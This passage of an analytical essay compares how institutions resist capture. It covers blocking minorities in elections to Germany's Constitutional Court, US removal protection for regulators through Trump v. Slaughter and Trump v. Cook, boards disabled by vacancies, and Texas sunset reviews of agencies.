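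At the federal level, a party with a blocking minority could likewise demand to choose some judges in return for its votes. The Constitutional Court may have to decide whether to ban that party, and three judges in a senate can prevent a ban. Even if the party chose no judges, it could reject candidates it expected to rule against it.

Thuringia's parliament partly got around the problem by letting constitutional judges stay on past the age limit of 68 until a successor is elected. The AfD objected that this could make them judges for life and reduces the pressure on parliament to agree on a replacement. According to inSüdthüringen's *Neue Regeln im Gesetz*, the party's legal spokesman suggested a final limit, for instance at 70.

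The AfD has a point that the rule weakens the pressure to compromise, since anyone who likes the outgoing judge now has a reason to block the successor. The federal rule, which the 2024 amendment wrote into the constitution, has the same drawback. But an age limit of 70 would again let the AfD empty seats by doing nothing. Keeping an elderly judge a few years too long seems a smaller risk than leaving the court without enough judges to decide cases.

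### Who can block an election in the Bundestag

To become a constitutional judge, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag and at least 316 votes, an absolute majority of its 630 members. If everyone votes, two-thirds is 420, so 211 members can block an election. The 2025 election produced these groups:

| Party | Seats |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 |
| AfD | 152 |
| SPD | 120 |
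| Greens | 85 |
| The Left | 64 |
| SSW (Danish and Frisian minorities) | 1 |

The governing CDU/CSU and SPD have 328 seats. With the Greens they have 413, seven short of the 420 needed at full attendance, so they would also need votes from the Left or the AfD. This is awkward for the CDU, which has a party resolution against cooperating with either. The AfD cannot block an election alone, but it and the Left together have 216 seats, five more than they need to block one.

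Absences can change the result. If the Greens and the Left stayed away and the AfD's 152 members voted against, the coalition's 328 votes would be 68 per cent of those cast, enough to elect the candidate.

The AfD won its 152 seats with 20.8 per cent of the vote. If parties below the threshold for entering parliament won the same share of the vote as in 2025, the AfD would need about 29 per cent to win 211 seats, enough to block any election of a judge in the Bundestag and any constitutional amendment.

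### The failed election of July 2025

The governing coalition itself caused the first serious failure under these numbers. On 11 July 2025 the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. The CDU/CSU had nominated Günter Spinner, a federal labour judge, and the SPD had nominated two law professors, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf and Ann-Katrin Kaufhold. A Bundestag committee had approved all three by a two-thirds majority.

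Many CDU/CSU members would not vote for Brosius-Gersdorf, mainly because of her views on abortion. She had written that there were good reasons to think the constitutional guarantee of human dignity applies only from birth. Opponents also campaigned against her online. On the morning of the vote, CDU/CSU leaders asked the SPD to postpone her election, citing allegations, which she rejected, about her doctoral thesis. The Bundestag took all three elections off the agenda.

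The CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left together had 477 votes, 57 more than needed. If everyone had attended and the AfD had voted against Brosius-Gersdorf, 58 dissenters in the CDU/CSU could have defeated her. She withdrew in August, and the SPD nominated Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge, in her place. On 25 September the Bundestag elected Emmenegger, Kaufhold and Spinner.

Sauer had praised the two-thirds vote for keeping out "extreme" candidates. Whether it did so here depends on whether one considers Brosius-Gersdorf's position on abortion extreme. The position is controversial but has support among German constitutional lawyers. The rule did at least lead to a compromise within eleven weeks. It also showed future opponents that they need to persuade only a few dozen members of one large party to block a candidate.

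### How the other house can step in

The procedure for breaking a deadlock is in the Constitutional Court Act. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024) explains the stages, which would run as follows for a judge chosen by the Bundestag whose term ends on 30 June:

1. The Bundestag may elect a successor from the end of March, three months before the term ends.
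2. If it has elected nobody by the end of August, it must ask the court for suggestions. The court may also make them without being asked, so the Bundestag cannot stall the procedure by keeping quiet.
3. All the court's judges together propose candidates, which the drafters expected to take about a month. The Bundestag is free to choose somebody else.
4. The proposal starts a further three-month period, which would end around the end of December.
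5. After that, the Bundesrat may elect the successor as well. The Bundestag keeps its right to do so, and whichever house first reaches its own two-thirds majority fills the seat.

The law then treats the new judge as the Bundestag's choice, so the Bundestag elects the judge's successor. The same procedure applies in reverse if the Bundesrat is deadlocked. Sauer suggested allowing six months after the court's proposal instead of three, to give the blocked house more time to compromise.

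The procedure had already reached its later stages for one of the seats in the 2025 dispute. The Bundestag had missed its deadline for replacing Josef Christ, and the court proposed Spinner in the spring. By the September vote, the Bundesrat could have elected Christ's successor, but it left the choice to the Bundestag, so the procedure has not yet been properly tested.

It would probably work against the AfD. In the Bundesrat a judge needs 46 of 69 votes, so 24 can block an election. State governments cast these votes, so winning seats in a state parliament doesn't help a party there unless it also enters government. Even if the AfD governed all five eastern states outside Berlin, it would control only 19 votes and would still need Hesse or another large western state to block an election.

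The AfD complained that the procedure deprives the opposition of its say and could exclude more than a third of voters. The procedure would take most of the bargaining power from a party that is strong in the Bundestag but absent from state governments. The replacement judge would still need broad agreement, because the Bundesrat cannot lower its own threshold.

The procedure helps much less when the large parties disagree, as they did in 2025. The CDU and CSU lead the governments of Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia, Hesse, Schleswig-Holstein and Saxony, which together have 25 votes in the Bundesrat. If those governments had shared the objections to Brosius-Gersdorf, they could have blocked her there too. Smaller parties can also add to a deadlock by making their state abstain, which counts as a no.

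Both houses could also fail to elect a judge for different reasons. The AfD might block a candidate in the Bundestag with 211 seats, while disputes within state coalitions keep the candidate below 46 votes in the Bundesrat. Outgoing judges would stay on, but nobody could replace a judge who died. A senate has eight judges and needs six to decide a case, so three such vacancies would leave it unable to rule.

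In that situation, the Bundestag could still lower the threshold by ordinary law, which is the best argument for having kept it out of the Basic Law. With 630 members, a hostile party needs 211 seats to block elections but 316 to abolish the two-thirds vote by itself. Leaving the threshold in ordinary law is therefore safer than entrenching it while such a party holds 211 to 315 seats, but more dangerous once it reaches 316. Parliament can't wait until the danger is acute to entrench the rule, because a party with 211 seats can also block the necessary amendment.

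## Fixed terms and removal protection in the United States

The president nominates the members of American regulatory commissions, and the Senate confirms them by a simple majority rather than two-thirds. Their protection comes from long fixed terms, which Germany's constitutional judges also have, and from limits on dismissal.

Congress first combined these features in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. In 1914 it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law and became the model for many other agencies. The FTC has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president may dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

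Staggered terms make a president wait before he can replace a majority. The party cap normally leaves two seats for the other party, whose commissioners can read the files and publish dissents even if they lose every vote. Both protections depend on the limit on dismissal, because a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can open seats whenever he likes. He can also leave the other party's seats empty, since the cap limits how many members one party may have but doesn't require anyone to fill the rest.

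### How quickly seats should open

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms. If every member serves a full term and the Senate confirms each successor at once, its seats open more slowly than the FTC's.

| | Federal Reserve Board | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 7 | 5 |
| Length of term | 14 years | 7 years |
| Average time between expiries | 2 years | 1.4 years |
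| Seats that expire in one presidential term | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Seats needed for a majority | 4 | 3 |
| When expiry alone gives a new president that majority | Eighth year | Third to fifth year |

Governors' terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years, and presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years. A president who takes office in 2029 could therefore fill seats in 2030 and 2032. A re-elected president could fill two more in 2034 and 2036, and would have appointed a majority only at the start of the eighth year.

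FTC seats expire less evenly than the average suggests. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, so seats still expire in five consecutive Septembers, followed by two years with none. A president who took office in 2025 gets expiries in 2025 and 2026, then none until 2029. A president who takes office in 2029 gets one every year, twice as many in total, and can fill three of the five seats by the third year.

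These figures also count seats regardless of which party holds them. With a cap of three commissioners per party, a new president usually inherits two from his own party and needs only one more for a party majority.

### How quickly they do open

In practice, members leave early. Joe Biden appointed four new Federal Reserve governors between May 2022 and September 2023, so he had chosen a majority of the board less than three years into his presidency. If seats had opened only when terms expired, he would have filled one by then. Donald Trump had also appointed four new governors during his first term, and neither president had dismissed anybody to do so. One of Biden's four, the economist Lisa Cook, served the last two years of Janet Yellen's unfinished term, then received a full term running to 2038.

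Few governors therefore serve close to the full fourteen years. Even when a statute stops a president from removing members, they can still leave for a better-paid job or when a new president replaces them as chair. At the FTC, the outgoing chair customarily resigns soon after a president of the other party takes office, which usually gives the new president the one seat they need.

Neal Devins and David Lewis argue in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that growing polarisation has made party majorities more important to presidents' control of commissions, because presidents now appoint more committed partisans and commissioners from the other party are more likely to resist the president. On this account, staggered terms and removal protection matter most early in a presidency, while the old majority is still in place. Slow Senate confirmations can lengthen that period.

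A president can appoint a majority of a body's members and still not control it. Trump chose Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2017 and soon attacked him publicly over interest rates. Protection from dismissal allows appointees to make decisions that the president who chose them opposes.

Economists use the turnover of central bank governors as a rough measure of whether they are protected from removal in practice. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared the legal independence of central banks with how often their governors changed. A turnover rate of 0.25 a year means that the average governor lasts four years, about as long as a government. If governors leave faster than that, governments are probably replacing them with people they prefer. In Argentina the rate was 0.93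 between 1950 and 1989, so the average governor lasted about 13 months, although the legal term was four years.

They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover predicted inflation better. In developing countries, the statutes were evidently a poor guide to practice. But turnover is also a flawed measure of independence. High inflation can cause a governor to lose the job, as Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan showed in a 2008 study of central bankers' departures, so the cause may run both ways. A governor who keeps the job for ten years by doing whatever the finance minister wants will also look independent.

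### Humphrey's Executor

The legal dispute over removal protection began with William Humphrey, whom President Herbert Hoover had appointed to the Federal Trade Commission. Humphrey told newspapers that the commission was an instrument of oppression and accused it of spreading socialist propaganda. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to regulation. When Humphrey refused to resign, Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 without citing any of the statutory causes for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

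Roosevelt could cite *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court had held that President Wilson could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They described the FTC's work as partly "quasi-legislative", since it filled in the details of laws and reported to Congress, and partly "quasi-judicial", since it decided cases. They held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect its members. They added that officials cannot be relied on to defy someone who can dismiss them at will.

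The ruling protected an opponent of strong regulation from a president who wanted more regulation. It also encouraged Congress to create more commissions of the same kind. Within weeks, the House of Representatives cited the ruling as its reason for adding removal protection to the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, which deals with disputes between employers and unions.

### The FTC dismissals of 2025

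On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule what it thought was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 91-year-old precedent.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named one of the Republicans as chair, and the outgoing Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as custom required. That left two members from each party. In March, while his nominee for Khan's seat awaited Senate confirmation, he dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

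Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018 to one of the seats reserved in practice for the other party. He didn't need to dismiss her to control the commission, because Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority once the Senate confirmed his nominee. The dismissals gave him control a few weeks sooner and removed the only commissioners likely to object internally.

Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September 2025 without explanation, so she was out of office while it considered the case.

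### Who answers for a regulator

Chief Justice John Roberts began his opinion with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a president. One person cannot carry out all federal laws, so the president needs officials to act for him. In Roberts's view, those officials use the president's power, and the president can answer for its use only if he can dismiss them. Otherwise, voters can't tell whom to blame when a regulator makes a bad decision.

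For historical support, Roberts relied on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, in which James Madison argued that junior officials should depend on senior ones, senior ones on the president, and the president on the community. Congress then passed laws on the assumption that the president had the power of removal. The three dissenting justices argued that the debate settled only whether the president had any power to remove officials without the Senate's consent, and left open whether Congress could limit the grounds for removal.

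The majority then rejected the description of the FTC on which *Humphrey's Executor* had rested. Under some 80 statutes, the commission writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can run into billions of dollars. The majority regarded this as plainly executive work, and noted that the court had admitted in 1988 that even the FTC's 1935 powers would count as partly executive. This was the strongest part of the opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, didn't argue that the FTC lacks executive power, but that later cases had allowed removal protection even for officials who have some.

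Roberts also denied that commissioners whom a president cannot dismiss are free of politics. He wrote that they lose the president's protection as well as his oversight, which often results in "increased subservience to congressional direction". He cited a 2009 opinion signed by four justices and a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters. Kagan had written that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them.

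Congress can strongly influence a regulator by cutting its budget, summoning its members and rewriting its powers. It keeps all these tools when the president is allowed to dismiss commissioners. The regulator then also answers to the president, who may shield it from Congress when he agrees with it and dismiss its members when he doesn't. The opinion also offered no evidence of how often protected commissions have followed Congress's wishes.

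### The dissenters' reply

Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters, but she said the Constitution is also meant to promote stability and impartial administration. She thought Congress and the president should decide how to balance these aims, as they had done together since 1887. Presidents already had influence over the FTC before 2026. They chose its chair, could use the budget to affect its policies and could dismiss a commissioner for real misconduct. The agency's priorities had changed under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

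She also showed how much of the design depends on removal protection. Without it, a president can evade a party cap by dismissing every member from the other party, and can end a seven-year term whenever he wants. He could also reduce a five-member board to its chair, and the FTC had only two members when the court ruled.

Another difficulty with the accountability argument is that voters choose a president for many reasons and can seldom punish him for a single decision by one regulator. They cannot vote out a second-term president, although they can punish his party. Roberts could fairly answer that voters have even less control over a commissioner with a seven-year term.

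Slaughter suggested that courts should accept any reasonable limit Congress places on removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Department of Justice, beyond the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing so drastic in almost a century under *Humphrey's Executor*, and that courts could intervene if Congress ever stopped a president from performing his constitutional duties.

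The court removed the protection but left the FTC's powers as they were. Congress had given those powers to a bipartisan board, and the president alone can now dismiss the people who hold them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, saw the danger and wanted the court to go further by returning lawmaking to Congress and judging to the courts. Congress can't easily take the powers back itself. It delegated them by ordinary legislation, on the understanding that the commissions would be independent, but the president can veto a bill to recover them, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

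### What the Slaughter ruling left open

The majority did not define executive power, because it thought the FTC was an easy case. It said that Congress may still set up independent bodies to help with Congress's own work, and it distinguished investigating and reporting from suing. An auditor that only reports to Congress may therefore keep its protection from removal, but a regulator that can fine companies almost certainly cannot. This difference also affects how Congress could design an AI regulator.

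The ruling did not decide whether the president can dismiss judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. It also left open what protection from removal lower-ranking officials and career civil servants have. Sotomayor found little in the majority's reasoning to protect them, since they also exercise some executive power and Madison's "chain of dependence" was meant to include the lowest officers.

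A year earlier, the court had hinted at one more exception, for the Federal Reserve. In May 2025 it allowed Trump to keep two officials out of office while they challenged their dismissals: Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The order distinguished the Federal Reserve from these boards as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Kagan objected that the central bank's independence rests on the same legal foundations as the two boards'.

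### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

That exception was tested within months. On 20 August 2025, the head of the federal housing finance regulator published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she must resign. Cook stayed, and on 25 August he announced that he had removed her for cause. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

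If Cook had resigned, Trump could have filled her seat without a legal test. Because she refused, the dispute went to court, and a district judge ordered that she keep working. The Supreme Court left that order in force by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as Slaughter's case.

The government had conceded that the Federal Reserve's removal protection was constitutional but argued that it was very weak. The Federal Reserve Act allows dismissal "for cause" without defining the term. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause, and that if courts could review his decision, any concern about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence should be enough. Cook argued that only ineligibility or poor performance in office counted as cause, which would have ruled out anything that happened before her appointment.

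The majority rejected both definitions. Courts can review the president's reasons for removing a governor, and he must meet "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The question is whether the misconduct makes the governor unfit for the post or is an excuse for finding a more agreeable replacement. The majority feared that a lower standard would let a president use any past mistake as a pretext, and that governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

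It then decided the case on procedure. In two judgments from 1901 and 1903, the court had said that an official with a fixed term must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond before dismissal. The majority read the Federal Reserve Act with that rule in mind because Congress wrote it later, in 1913. The official's response may be brief and in writing, but the president must explain the evidence, give the official a way to answer and set a deadline. A social media post that told Cook to resign and linked to a news article met none of these requirements.

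The majority also held that a court may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit if she is likely to win and meets the usual conditions for such an order. The government had wanted courts to wait until the case ended and then perhaps award back pay. That would have left the president with an empty seat for years, even if he lost. When the court ruled, Cook was still in office ten months after her supposed dismissal. Wilcox and Harris had been out of office for more than a year, because in their cases the court had thought keeping a dismissed official in power would do more harm than keeping her out.

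### The exception for central banking

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the removal protection was unconstitutional, so the majority decided that question too. The majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and presidents did not control. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a bank's credit. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the modern form of the same tradition. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and privately owned regional banks have a say in its policy.

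The historical comparison between the Federal Reserve and the two early national banks is weaker than the majority suggested. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five and could dismiss them. The bank's independence came from its private owners, whereas the Federal Reserve Act protects presidential appointees from removal. Thomas also argued that the early banks, unlike the Federal Reserve, did not regulate. The majority disagreed, describing them as a watchdog over state banks.

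Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, said the two rulings were in "serious tension". In the first, the court had said that any agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power and must answer to the president. But the Federal Reserve enforces banking law and can seek penalties of up to a million dollars a day. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She also objected that the court had answered a constitutional question the government had expressly declined to raise.

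Sotomayor, who joined the majority in Cook's case, criticised the same inconsistency from the opposite position. She argued that if the founders knew politics should stay out of some government functions, there was no reason to limit that principle to monetary policy. Nuclear safety and product safety have no eighteenth-century equivalent, so an argument from history favours the few functions that happened to exist then.

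Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majority opinions, so few justices firmly support the distinction between the Federal Reserve and other agencies. The majority also limited the exception for the Federal Reserve by refusing to say that Congress could give it further regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. This makes it risky for Congress to try to protect another regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve.

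The economic case for excepting the central bank is easier to defend than the historical one. A president has an obvious reason to want lower interest rates before an election, and the resulting inflation may come only after it. But the motive to make a competition regulator spare his donors is just as obvious. The difference may be one of degree, since doubt about a central bank can upset markets within hours, a danger Kavanaugh emphasised in his separate opinion.

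### After the two rulings

Sherman (2026), in the Associated Press report *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*, described the combined effect as a dramatic expansion of presidential power with one important exception. A week later, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) also treated Cook's case as the only exception so far for high-level executive officials. It suggested that courts might look for other institutions with precedents from the founding era.

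Cook's victory was limited. The justices did not decide whether she committed fraud or whether the allegation would justify removal, and they said that Trump may try again if he follows the procedure. The courts could then examine his reasons. Congress could also change her protection by ordinary law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could list specific causes for dismissal or let the president dismiss governors at will. The ruling protects Cook from a president acting alone, but she could still lose that protection if the president's party controls Congress and is willing to amend the Act.

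The part of the judgment about staying in office during a lawsuit may help other officials. But they still have to show that their dismissal was probably unlawful, which the ruling against Slaughter makes very difficult for the head of an ordinary regulator. In a separate case, the court left Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, in her post while she challenges her dismissal, without ruling on whether it was lawful.

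### How vacancies stop a board

Vacancies could stop the five-seat regulator from working even if nobody were dismissed, and they have disabled real American boards too. The Merit Systems Protection Board has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. Members serve seven-year terms and may stay for up to one extra year while they wait for a successor.

In January 2017 the board fell to one member. Trump was slow to nominate replacements, and the Senate didn't confirm those he eventually chose. The last member's extra year ended in early 2019, which left all three seats empty. The board could not decide appeals again until March 2022, when the Senate confirmed two of Biden's nominees. By then almost 3,800 cases were waiting. For five years federal employees could not get a final ruling from the board if either side asked for a review, even though nobody had dismissed a member or changed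 the board's powers.

The same thing happened faster in 2025. Trump dismissed Harris in February, and another member retired at the end of that month. Lower courts reinstated Harris and removed her again until the Supreme Court intervened, first with a temporary order by Roberts in April and then with the May order. That left one member, and the board could not decide appeals until a second joined in October. During those months, the administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees, many of whom appealed. Administrative judges could still hear their cases, but the board could not review the decisions.

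The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, with one seat already vacant, Trump dismissed the three Democrats, leaving one Republican and no quorum. The remaining member and the staff could continue some existing work, but the board could not issue a report or start an investigation in its own name. Its statute contains no removal clause, so the dismissed members had a weaker legal case than Slaughter's.

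A board that acts without a quorum puts its decisions at risk. In 2008 and 2009, the National Labor Relations Board had only two members, who decided nearly 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the board needed at least three members to use its powers, which undermined all of those decisions.

FTC commissioners, like German constitutional judges, may stay until a successor arrives, but since the ruling against Slaughter the president can end this protection by dismissing them. Congress could instead lower a board's quorum so that it can act despite vacancies. The FTC bases its quorum on the number of members in office, so it can still act with two commissioners. This keeps the agency running after a purge, but leaves it controlled by the commissioners the president has kept. A fixed quorum of three would have stopped the two remaining Republicans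 from acting alone, but it would also have let a president who wanted no competition enforcement shut the FTC down by refusing to fill its seats.

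## Agencies that expire in Texas

State law gives most Texas agencies an expiry date, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to renew it. Inaction can therefore abolish a Texas agency, whereas a president who leaves a federal board's seats empty can disable the board but a later president can fill them. Texas adopted this system in 1977, partly to limit the growth of government. It was the second state to create a commission to review agencies for renewal, according to *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017), an article published by the state comptroller's office.

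### Two years of review

The Department of State Health Services comes up in 2027. Under the timetable in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), its review has five stages:

1. By September 2025 the department had to send the commission a report evaluating its own work and naming its problems.
2. The commission's staff study the department, take comments from the public and publish recommendations.
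3. The commission holds a public hearing, where the department responds. At a second meeting the commissioners vote on what to recommend, including whether the department should continue.
4. The recommendations go into a bill, which the legislature can amend like any other during its session in the first half of 2027.
5. If the bill becomes law, the department normally continues for another 12 years. If it fails, the department loses its legal basis that September and has up to a year to wind up its business.

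The commission has twelve members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public. The speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public. The governor appoints none of the members but chooses the boards that run many of the agencies under review. The *Texas Sunset Act* bars the two public members, but not the ten legislators, from working in a business regulated by an agency under review or lobbying for one.

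The schedule lists 134 bodies over 12 years, or about 22 in each two-year cycle. The legislature can also bring a date forward. It did this to the Public Utility Commission, which oversees the electricity market, after a severe winter storm in 2021. Two years later it gave the commission much more money but renewed it for only six years. The legislature had good reasons to watch the commission closely, but a legislature could also use short renewals to keep a regulator it disliked under constant threat of closure.

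### The commission's record

By September 2025 the commission had counted 603 reviews since 1977. The state had abolished 42 agencies and programmes, equivalent to about 7 per cent of reviews, and merged or transferred another 54, or about 9 per cent. The commission's tally doesn't include the number of agencies continued, and readers can't work it out by subtraction because many agencies have had several reviews and the legislature cannot abolish some of the others. According to Mulverhill, the legislature continues most agencies.

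The commission also reports that 80 per cent of its recommendations for changes in the law have passed since 2001. *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2025) gives the share as 78 per cent in 2025, when six of eight review bills passed. Mulverhill compares the 80 per cent with the roughly 20 per cent of all Texas bills that pass. This comparison is too favourable to the commission, because legislators know that rejecting a renewal bill may close an agency, and ten of the twelve commissioners are legislators who can judge beforehand what their colleagues will accept.

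The commission claims savings of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. That total includes $135 million projected over five years from the 2025 changes, almost all of which depends on shorter waits for prison rehabilitation programmes. The commission expected those changes to cost the state $1.8 million over the first two years. Even if all the projected savings materialise, $1.1 billion over four decades is small for a state that had a $33 billion surplus in 2023.

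All these figures come from the body whose work they measure, though there is some outside checking. In *A Report on The Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (2024), the Texas State Auditor's Office tested whether agencies had made selected management changes that they reported as complete. But an agency can carry out every recommendation without getting better at its main job.

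Some other American states adopted sunset laws and later repealed or suspended them. Those legislatures evidently doubted that the reviews were worth the effort, but that doesn't show that reviews leave agencies unchanged. A better test would compare the complaints resolved or accidents prevented by agencies just after a review with those of similar agencies still waiting for theirs. The Texas schedule allows this comparison, though imperfectly, because the legislature reviews troubled agencies earlier.

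### The Medical Board in 2017

The boards that license Texas doctors, psychologists, counsellors, social workers and family therapists were due to expire on 1 September 2017. They regulated more than 200,000 jobs, according to Community Impact (2017). The legislature usually passes a "safety net" bill each session to postpone expiry for agencies whose own bills have failed. That year the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members, delayed business until the House version of the safety net bill missed a deadline.

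That left the Senate version, and the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, could decide whether it advanced. On 17 May he said he first wanted the House to act on several bills, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported. Two were essential to him, one on property taxes and one restricting which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Neither concerned how the Medical Board supervised doctors. The House did not meet his demands, the Senate did not pass the safety net bill, and the regular session ended on 29 May.

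Governor Greg Abbott then had to call a special session. He put the renewals first and promised to add 19 other subjects, including the bathroom bill, once the renewals had passed. The House approved the renewals unanimously on 11 August (Associated Press, 2017), and Abbott signed them the same day (The Texas Tribune, 2017). Patrick's tactic had won him a second attempt at passing a bathroom law, but he still lacked the votes, and the special session ended without one.

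The boards could have stayed open until September 2018 under the year allowed for winding up, but the laws requiring people to hold a licence were also due to expire. Joey Longley, a former director of the Sunset commission, told The Texas Tribune (2017) that anybody could then have called themselves a doctor. The legislature has since separated the two deadlines for some agencies. When it renewed the state's environmental regulator in 2023, it removed the expiry date from the statute under which the agency works, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2022-23* (2023).

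Holding back the renewal gave Patrick leverage only because no serious faction wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The transport department had been in the same position in 2009, when its renewal failed and the legislature needed a special session to save it. An expiry date therefore puts the most pressure on the most necessary regulators, even if nobody objects to their work.

### The plumbing board in 2019

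The dispute over the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners was about the board's own work. The board licensed about 58,000 plumbers, and its renewal bill would have closed it and moved its work to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which already oversaw more than two dozen other occupations. The Texas Tribune (2019) reported the case for the move, which was that applicants had to travel to Austin for the exam and that the board could take eight months to send a licence to someone who had finished the required training. The larger department thought it could do this in a few weeks. Plumbers replied that strict licensing protected the public, which is true of the training and the exam but does little to explain the delay in sending licences.

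Some House members wanted a slower transfer, but negotiators from the two chambers removed an amendment by Representative Senfronia Thompson that would have delayed it until 2021. Thompson then opposed the bill, and the House rejected it by 88 votes to 57. Representative Chris Paddie asked for another vote and lost by 76 to 68. A safety net bill could still have saved the board, but the negotiators working on it missed their deadline. Thompson said that Paddie could have bypassed the negotiators and put that bill to a vote that night, but he did not.

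So the board and the state licensing law were both due to expire on 1 September. The vote against new management would also end state regulation of plumbing, which neither the plumbers nor the supporters of the transfer had asked for.

Abbott refused to call another special session. On 13 June he suspended the board's expiry until 31 May 2021 by executive order, reproduced in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners Active*. He relied on his powers under the Texas Disaster Act and cited the need to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier. The legislature later renewed the board, which is next due for review in 2033.

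The order prevented much disruption, but it also meant that one elected official could decide whether a regulator survived the legislature's failure to act. An agency investigating the governor's donors would have had less reason to expect such an order than the plumbing examiners, whose work rarely threatens a governor.

### Review without automatic abolition

The Texas Act combines a scheduled review with automatic abolition, but some bodies get only the review. For example, the Act forbids the abolition of river authorities, which manage the state's rivers. The legislature still passed bills in 2023 and 2025 containing changes for eight of them, without an expiry date to force it to act. These changes were small and uncontroversial, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a disputed reform.

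The Texas Ethics Commission enforces disclosure rules for campaign money and lobbying, so legislators are among the people it checks. It cannot expire, because the state constitution created it. When its review bill failed in 2025, it continued under its existing law. If it had an ordinary expiry date, legislators could have closed it just by disagreeing about how to improve it. But this protection also meant they could ignore the proposed changes to the law, and the next review is twelve years away.

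The review was still useful, because the Sunset commission can direct an agency to change its management without legislation. It told the Ethics Commission to monitor a software contract properly and collect better data. It issued 106 such directives across all the bodies reviewed in that cycle, while the legislature made 100 changes to statutes.

The state doesn't need an expiry date to abolish an agency either. In 2023 the legislature passed a law closing the Anatomical Board, which oversaw donated bodies, and moving its work to the funeral regulator. In 2025 it let the Texas Lottery Commission expire after a critical review and a series of mistakes, but it still had to pass a law to transfer the lottery to another body.

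Defenders of automatic abolition can point out that the Texas legislature normally meets for only about five months every two years, and most bills fail. Mulverhill notes that the threat of closure is usually enough to get a renewal passed. A review with no deadline might only produce a report that nobody reads. Expiry can also weaken an industry's influence over its regulator. Companies that are happy with a captured agency normally need only to block reform, but at the expiry date they need a majority to renew the agency.

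That advantage is smaller than it looks, because industries are good at assembling legislative majorities. Regulators under review must, where practicable, notify everyone they license about the public hearing. Plumbers therefore hear about a review of the plumbing board, but most of their customers do not. Plumbers' opposition helped defeat the transfer in 2019, and the board remains separate.

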